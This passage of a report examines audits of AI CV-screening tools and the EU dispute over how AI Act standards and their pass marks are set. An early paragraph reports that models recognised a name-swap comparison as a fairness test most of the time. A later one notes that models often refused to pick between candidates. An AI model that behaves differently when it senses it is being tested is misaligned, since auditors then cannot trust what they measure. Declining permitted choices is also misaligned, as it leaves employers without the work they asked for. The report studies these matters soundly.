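The studies also tested different models. Gao and colleagues found opposite biases in models from different years. Keita and colleagues included GPT-3.5, an old model that few employers would choose today, while Vohra and Ravikiran tested newer ones. Only Qwen3.5-397B appears in both name-only audits, and Gao and colleagues found that it favoured Black names by about one point. A one-point gap in one model would shift a five-model average by only 0.2 points, which is hard to tell from chance.

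A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four identical applications together, under names associated with different races. The models always ranked them equal, and when asked afterwards what the request was for, their answers described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. But the models also ranked applicants equal when only a hobby differed, so the ties don't show that they were hiding a preference. When the researchers disguised the comparison by mixing applications of different quality, the models mentioned a fairness test only 2% of the time, and their rankings still showed no clear racial bias.

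They did show an effect of order. The candidate listed first gained about 0.11 places in a ranking of four, roughly twice the largest effect of race or gender on the same measure, though that difference could be due to chance. If a recruiter pastes in CVs alphabetically, Adams has a small advantage over Young. An auditor who always listed the White candidate first would mistake this for racial bias, and could avoid the error by randomising the order.

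*Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) applied ten audit methods to ten leading models. The methods could detect bias, but they generally didn't agree on which models were more biased. This is a problem for employers choosing between models, because a vendor could pick the method that ranks its product best.

### The same qualifications in different words

Irrelevant details other than a name could also change an applicant's score. For *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote profiles of 102 fictional candidates for 17 occupations and turned each into five CVs with the same qualifications. The original used bullet points. Of the other four, one was wordier, one was written in paragraphs, one was polished in the style of an AI writing assistant, and one was slightly scrambled, as happens when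 software extracts text from a file. An automatic check rejected any version that lost or added a relevant fact.

Six small language models scored every CV separately. Chen and Xiao then compared candidates for the same job in pairs, first using the original CVs and then each of the other versions. The result changed in between 28.5% and 45.6% of the comparisons, depending on the model.

These figures make the models look slightly worse than they are. A change from a tie to a narrow preference counts as a flip, and a fifth of the pairs were equally qualified candidates, for whom a tie is the right answer. Some flips also corrected a mistake. The models had at most about 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models, which may be more stable. But the best of them, Llama-3.1-8B, still changed its answer in 29.6% of comparisons when the presentation changed, although it put the stronger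 candidate first in 78% of the pairs with a clear right answer.

BM25, a standard method that scores documents by the words they share with a query, is much simpler than the language models in the study but was more stable than all of them. It changed only 4% of its comparisons, partly because the rewritten CVs kept many of the keywords it counts. A buyer who asked only about robustness would therefore choose BM25, even though it put the stronger candidate first only 49% of the time.

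The same can happen with fairness. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) audited eight AI platforms and found that several that appeared relatively unbiased could not distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience. The paper calls this the "Illusion of Neutrality". As with hiring by lottery, the results can look fair without giving the employer any information about who can do the job.

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested whether larger models could identify the better candidate. They took a CV that met all the requirements in a real job advert, then removed one to three required qualifications or added one to three preferred ones, so they knew which version was better. Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly in 96% of pairs on average. GPT-4o-mini did so in 50% to 59% of pairs when the CVs differed by a single qualification. In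 most errors, the models refused to choose rather than picking the weaker candidate. On real CVs from an online forum, altered in the same way, the models' scores were nine points lower on average.

### What a name swap misses

A tool can ignore names and still select groups unequally. Suppose 60% of applicants in group A and 30% in group B live within five miles of the office, and a tool selects only those applicants. Changing the name never changes the decision, so the flip rate and the gap are both zero. But the tool selects group B at half the rate of group A, which would fail the four-fifths rule.

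In legal terms, a name swap tests for unequal treatment of the same applicant, while comparing selection rates tests for unequal results among different applicants. A tool can pass either test and fail the other, so an audit that reports only a name swap can't rule out indirect discrimination. Employers also can't solve the problem by deleting names from CVs. The pain-management audit cites research on nine models in which the text of CVs still revealed applicants' identities after the obvious details were removed.

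A name is also an imperfect signal of race. *AgentFairBench* (2026), the source of the profiles that Vohra and Ravikiran used, notes that names can suggest social class as well, and that its names don't indicate disability, age or national origin. A tool that passes a name test has therefore not been tested for bias against older or disabled applicants.

### Why hiring has no biopsy

None of these audits measures predictive validity. Castleman and colleagues know which CV lists more of the qualifications in the advert, but not who would do the job better. If the advert asks for a degree that the job doesn't need, a model that always prefers graduates gets a perfect score.

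Researchers can biopsy a mole that software classified as harmless, but an employer has no ratings for people it never hired, as in the call-centre test. If a tool wrongly rejects everyone who is changing careers, the employer never sees a career changer succeed, so its records contain no evidence of the mistake.

Leaving out rejected applicants can also make a tool's scores look less predictive than they are. Suppose the scores have a correlation of 0.5 with performance among all applicants, and the employer hires the top 20%. Those hired all have similarly high scores, so the correlation among them falls to about 0.26. If there are 100 of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.43, so the employer couldn't tell whether the tool was useful or nearly useless.

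Psychologists have a standard correction that uses the spread of scores among all applicants to estimate what the correlation between score and performance would have been if everyone had been hired. It assumes that score and performance are linked in the same way among low scorers as among high scorers. That may be true, but the employer can't check because it has no low scorers on its staff. The correction is also less dependable when recruiters based their decisions partly on something they didn't record, such as an impression from an interview.

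The most direct solution is to score applicants, hire some without looking at the scores, and compare the scores with how well those hired are working a year later. A large call centre with high staff turnover might manage this, though it would have to accept some weaker staff and justify choosing by lottery to the applicants who lost. A hospital could not reasonably hire surgeons that way. Interviewing a random sample of rejected applicants costs less, but it produces only another opinion about how they would have done.

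Even for those hired, the measure of performance is usually a manager's rating, which has the same weaknesses as the call-centre supervisors' ratings. If managers can see the tool's scores, they may also rate high scorers more generously, which would make the tool look more accurate than it is.

Using other AI models as judges doesn't solve the problem. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), a CV-screening system, took the "right" answers for its tests from three language models, whose final judgments differed on 39% of the CVs. Its developers treat this as a realistic picture of how recruiters disagree, but it also means that a tool's measured accuracy depends on which model the tester picks as judge.

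Agreement among experts would not settle the matter either. In *AgentFairBench*, experts agreed with 88% of the labels on the hiring profiles but only 67% of those on the emergency patients, partly because the clinician objected to treating a low-priority patient as a rejection. The higher figure for hiring does not necessarily mean that it has the better reference standard, because the experts judged profiles on paper and nobody had seen the applicants work.

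## Who sets the pass mark: the dispute over the standards bodies

An employer can't check how rejected applicants would have done in the job, so any pass mark for a hiring tool depends on somebody's judgement. In the EU, the standards committee JTC 21 decides how much of that judgement to leave to the companies that sell the tools. On 16 July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that outsiders can't find out whom the committee's members represent or what they discuss.

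The Ombudsman investigates complaints about EU institutions. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, so the group filed its complaint against the European Commission, which had asked them for the standards.

### What the group wanted

Corporate Europe Observatory began asking questions in December 2024. The European Commission (2025) replied that minutes and a participant list existed, but that only the participating experts could see them. In May 2025 the group formally requested the experts' affiliations and the agendas and minutes of the working group on risk and quality management. The Commission answered in August that its department did not receive the minutes directly and had no documents showing who the experts worked for.

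In its complaint, the group asked for public lists of affiliations, public minutes and working documents, and a better balance of interests on the committee. It also wanted consultants to name their clients. It argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law, as the Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction* (2016), so a private committee that writes them should work as openly as other lawmakers.

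The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she told the Commission that CEN and CENELEC will face "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues make a similar point about choosing metrics and pass marks for the melanoma detector.

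### What the Commission answered

The European Commission replied on 12 February 2026 that it supervises the standards from start to finish. It writes the request, sends observers to the meetings, and checks each finished standard before citing it in the Official Journal. Seven of its officials are registered as observers, who can advise but can't vote and don't draft. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. The Commission had also refused to accept ISO/IEC 42001 as a way to meet the Act's quality management rules, partly because "risk" has a different meaning in that standard. Even after a standard appears in the Official Journal, Parliament or a member state can object to it, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference.

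But it would not release the working documents. It argued that drafts and minutes have no legal effect and that publishing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. It also rejected the group's proposal to use the rules for the Commission's own expert groups. Those rules require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude anyone whose employer makes AI systems.

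That is a good reason not to copy the conflict-of-interest rule, but it doesn't justify keeping affiliations secret. If affiliations were public, an engineer from a company that sells hiring tools could still explain how such tools fail. The Commission also disclosed in its reply that five officials from its AI Office can log in to the committee's online folders, but the folders show only which national standards body appointed each expert. The Commission, which is responsible for "detailed monitoring" of the process, therefore can't use the folders to find out who the experts work for.

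In April 2026 Anjinho asked for a meeting about whether the Commission has legal means to require more openness (the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*).

According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), Anjinho found no maladministration in the decision of 25 November. Anjinho concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that its review of the finished standards was meaningful, and that it was working to bring in more of civil society. But Anjinho also encouraged the Commission to use its existing means to make the standards bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions. The announcement two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development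 of EU standards for AI* (2026), leads with the request for more openness.

Each side can find some support in this. The suggestions don't bind the Commission, so the affiliations may well stay private. The finding concerns the Commission's conduct, and Anjinho did not rule on whether a standards committee should decide how many missed melanomas are acceptable.

### Who drafts and who votes

About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the committee's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, according to ETUC. Experts write and revise the drafts in working groups, but the national standards bodies vote on the finished draft, and their members at home decide how each body votes. A trade union that loses an argument in the working group can try again in each country where it has people.

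EU law gives a special status to organisations that represent consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses. They help draft standards but cannot vote on them. Their influence varies considerably. Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the consumer body ANEC has experts in every group. ETUC, which represents trade unions, runs a task group on inclusiveness. By the Commission's account, the environmental coalition ECOS seems mostly to observe.

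The two sides describe the rest of the membership very differently. Corporate Europe Observatory's sample included 23 academics (16%) and 13 civil society representatives (9%), according to the unsigned article *Big tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*. The Commission cites a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

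Both could be right, because the Commission's category is much wider and an independent consultant may have clients in the industry. ETUC's survey also received only 146 responses from 195 eligible participants, and ETUC warns that they may not be representative. If 74 of the 146, just over half, came from outside industry, the share for the whole committee could be anywhere from 38% to 63%, depending on the 49 people who didn't reply. A public list of participants' employers and clients would settle most of the dispute.

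The number of participants from each side is a poor measure of influence, because drafting takes years and a large company can pay someone to attend every meeting. The EU gives the four organisations a total of about €4.2 million a year for work on all standards, not just those for AI. The Commission accepts that they still struggle with the cost and length of the process. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, proposes more funding for such organisations and a right to chair technical committees. It also proposes letting the Commission name additional civil society groups in each standardisation request and giving them free access to the work. The Commission could use this power to bring a disability organisation into the work on hiring tools.

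### A vote that a standard can skip

National standards bodies normally vote twice on a European standard, first during the enquiry, when they also comment on the draft, and then in a formal vote on the text the committee has revised in response. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided that drafts of the AI Act standards that pass the enquiry can go straight to publication. They also asked for a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish the six most delayed drafts.

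CEN-CENELEC defended the changes as exceptional and temporary. At the time, the duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, and CEN-CENELEC aimed to finish the standards by the end of that year. The working groups would still see every draft for final comments, and the enquiry would stay open to everyone.

Leaders of several of the standards projects asked for a return to the normal, consensus-driven process. MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reports that they believed using handpicked drafters broke the organisations' own rules and the principles of standardisation. The law firm CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) also reports that committee members warned the measures could undermine consensus. The committee's chair responded with a plan that took the concerns into account, according to ETUC.

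The most worrying detail is that if a draft skips the formal vote, the committee deals with comments from the enquiry in the *next* version of the standard. Suppose a draft required X-ray tools to have 85% sensitivity, most countries voted for it, and a radiologists' association pointed out that the figure was too low. The published standard would still require 85%, and makers who followed it would get the presumption of conformity until a revision replaced it. Defenders of skipping the vote can fairly reply that a year without any standard is also a problem, because every provider then sets its own level.

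So far the shortcut has mattered less than either side expected. The quality management standard failed its enquiry, so it wasn't eligible for the shortcut. The committee worked through the comments, and CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* confirms that the draft then went to a formal vote. If a few more countries had voted yes the first time, the committee could have left those comments for the second edition. Progress has still been slow. Only one harmonised standard for the Act had reached the Official Journal by December 2026, and the work on accuracy and robustness had started again.

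People also disagree about what caused the delay. Commission officials blamed a shortage of technical expertise. Slides in a Council of the EU paper mention the complexity of the subject, the time needed to build consensus, and the many experts who had never drafted a standard before. Wider participation could add to that last problem, because most of the consumer advocates and equality specialists the committee lacks would also be new to drafting standards.

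### Free to read, but only once it is law

Standards bodies sell their standards, so people have often had to pay to read rules that affect them. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that puts legal texts online, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the Commission for several harmonised standards on toy safety. The Commission refused. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the standards were part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that an overriding public interest required the Commission to disclose them.

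Within three months, on 31 May 2024, the applicants' lawyer asked for a further list of standards, and was still pursuing the request that November, according to the European Commission's *Your confirmatory application for access to documents under Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001* (2025). The Commission now accepts that it must disclose harmonised standards, but only after their references appear in the Official Journal. By that reasoning, the quality management standard for the AI Act became open to requests on 14 October 2026, and the draft standard on bias is not yet covered.

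The Ombudsman pointed out that the Court took no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. It is still legally unsettled whether the public interest extends to them. Free access to the finished text comes too late for readers to comment during the enquiry, when comments could still change it.

Free access to a standard also has limited value if the standard requires providers to choose their own pass marks. A rejected applicant who read it would learn that the hiring tool's maker had to justify its pass mark in writing, but not that the mark was 70%, or why.

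### Can a committee choose the number?

The Commission is the main defender of leaving technical content to the standards bodies. It argues that turning legal requirements into specifications takes "highly technical profiles and industry expertise", and that companies should have a central role because they will use the specifications. A committee also brings together competitors, customers and campaigners who can catch each other's mistakes. This works well for many questions. For example, engineers who have built X-ray software know which changes in an image cause problems, while few legislators do.

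Technical expertise helps less with setting the pass mark. A committee can calculate that raising the melanoma detector's sensitivity from 90% to 95% adds 998 false alarms for each extra cancer found, but its engineers have no special knowledge of whether finding that cancer justifies the false alarms. They also have a reason to oppose the stricter test if their employers' products would fail it.

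Under the Commission's checklist for reviewing standards, a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible, but it should also avoid interpreting the legal requirements. These criteria are hard to meet together. If the committee writes "95% sensitivity", it has interpreted "an appropriate level of accuracy", but if it avoids this by writing "the provider shall choose a level", it has left the choice open. The committee will probably argue that a choice with written reasons isn't arbitrary, which favours the procedural kind of standard that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues predict.

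### Disclosing the choice instead

In their 2024 article *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default*, Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that standards bodies should not settle such questions because their committees lack the democratic legitimacy to answer hard moral questions. They also argue that if a committee writes down only what its members already agree on, it leaves the hard questions to developers and creates a false sense of safety. They propose standards that require a minimum of testing, documentation and public reporting, so that people closer to each use of the system can decide.

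For the X-ray tool, this could mean publishing sensitivity and specificity at several decision thresholds. A hospital with plenty of radiologists could choose the setting that finds 96% of collapsed lungs, while one with a long queue might prefer one that finds 90% but raises half as many false alarms. This is better than a single European figure because the two hospitals are in different situations and both have doctors who can interpret the figures.

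Hiring is harder because the local decision-maker is the employer, and the applicants harmed by a wrong rejection have no say in the decision threshold. Disclosure rules also have a poor record so far. Student investigators found few of the audits that New York City requires. The US government has repealed its disclosure rule for predictive tools in hospital software, partly because clinicians rarely opened the disclosures.

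Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt could answer that New York asks for the wrong facts, because its audits don't have to show whether high scorers do the job well. A standard could require employers and suppliers to publish their definition of a good worker, the error rates and the reasons for the pass mark. Somebody would still have to check that they had done so, and have the power to act on the findings.

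### Leaving it to public authorities

Corporate Europe Observatory objects to the delegation itself. Its researcher Bram Vranken calls the decision to hand public policymaking on AI to a private body "deeply problematic". Voters can remove legislators, and companies and citizens can challenge a regulator in court, but the members of a standards working group are unelected. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell make a related argument that courts should decide when a difference between groups amounts to illegal discrimination.

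A regulator can set the pass mark, as the FDA did in its rule for skin-lesion software. The agency heard objections to fixed targets but still set a minimum sensitivity, so anyone who disagrees with the figure knows who chose it.

Europe's public authorities have mostly declined to set a pass mark. Parliament and the member states wrote "appropriate level" into the AI Act and left the details to others. The Court of Justice avoided naming a figure in *Seymour-Smith*, and courts hear cases only after somebody has suffered harm. The Commission can write common specifications itself, but in February 2026 it said it had no plans to. It would reconsider if standards from CEN and CENELEC failed its assessment, and in the meantime it might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

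### Numbers from the sector

Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards for shared principles and terms, with separate standards for each field that identify its particular risks and suitable tests. Providers could use a public repository to propose new methods and report what they had learned. The Commission's Joint Research Centre prefers a small number of standards that apply across sectors, with more specific rules only where they are needed. There are practical reasons to keep the number small. A committee that can't finish one accuracy standard would struggle to write one for each sector, and a company that sells the same language model to hospitals, banks and recruiters would have to reconcile them all.

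ETUC's newsletters list a joint international working group for healthcare, with projects on terminology, on bias, and on evaluating the safety and reliability of generative AI. The proposed specification on bias, ISO/IEC TS 26312, would give health organisations guidance on finding bias, such as lower accuracy for some groups of patients, when they buy, install and monitor a system. ETUC says the healthcare industry is very active in AI standardisation. Finance also has a working group. The newsletters mention no equivalent for recruitment, but they cover only a selection of projects.

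| | Health | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| International AI standards work | Joint working group with several projects | None listed |
| Professional guidance | FUTURE-AI | SIOP |
| Official figures | WHO targets for tuberculosis screening; FDA minimum for skin-lesion software | Four-fifths rule, which the EEOC has voted to rescind |
| Outside check before sale under the AI Act | Yes, for most diagnostic software | No |

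FUTURE-AI is a guideline for trustworthy AI in healthcare, published in *The BMJ* in 2025. A group of 117 experts from 50 countries agreed on 30 recommendations under six principles: fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. It recommends, for example, that developers identify the variations a tool will meet in real clinics and test it against them. Although the experts were writing only for healthcare, and not for banks or recruiters as well, they set no general pass mark for sensitivity or for a drop in performance. Their guideline instead covers how to choose one.

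The official figures in the table apply to much narrower tasks, such as screening for tuberculosis. "Health" is nearly as broad a category as "high-risk AI", so a sector standard could set meaningful figures only for individual tasks.

For hiring, the same approach would give numbers for only some qualities. Nobody can set a sensible minimum for the share of good applicants a tool finds, because nobody can count the good applicants it rejected. But a standard could require a correlation of at least 0.90, the textbook minimum, between the scores for the same CVs in two file formats. Crystal would have failed on at least one personality trait, which had a correlation of 0.82. A standard could also limit how often changing the name on a CV changes the decision. Neither test needs data about anyone's later performance, but a tool that gave everyone the same score would pass the name test.

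A recruitment standard might have to wait, because in September 2025 CEN and CENELEC put off registering new AI projects outside the Commission's request until the requested standards have been through their enquiries. Moving the decision to a sector also doesn't settle who should make it. If the companies that sell hiring tools dominated a recruitment committee, applicants would be no better represented than they are in JTC 21.

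Experts can also propose a figure for a public authority to adopt. A panel of professionals in California came up with the 80% test that federal agencies later adopted as the four-fifths rule. In the EU, a committee likewise writes the standard and the Commission decides whether to cite it. But the Commission says it may not interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the text follows the correct procedure and matches the law. If a committee did write "85% sensitivity" for X-ray tools, the Commission could refuse to cite the standard, but it couldn't change the figure to 95%.
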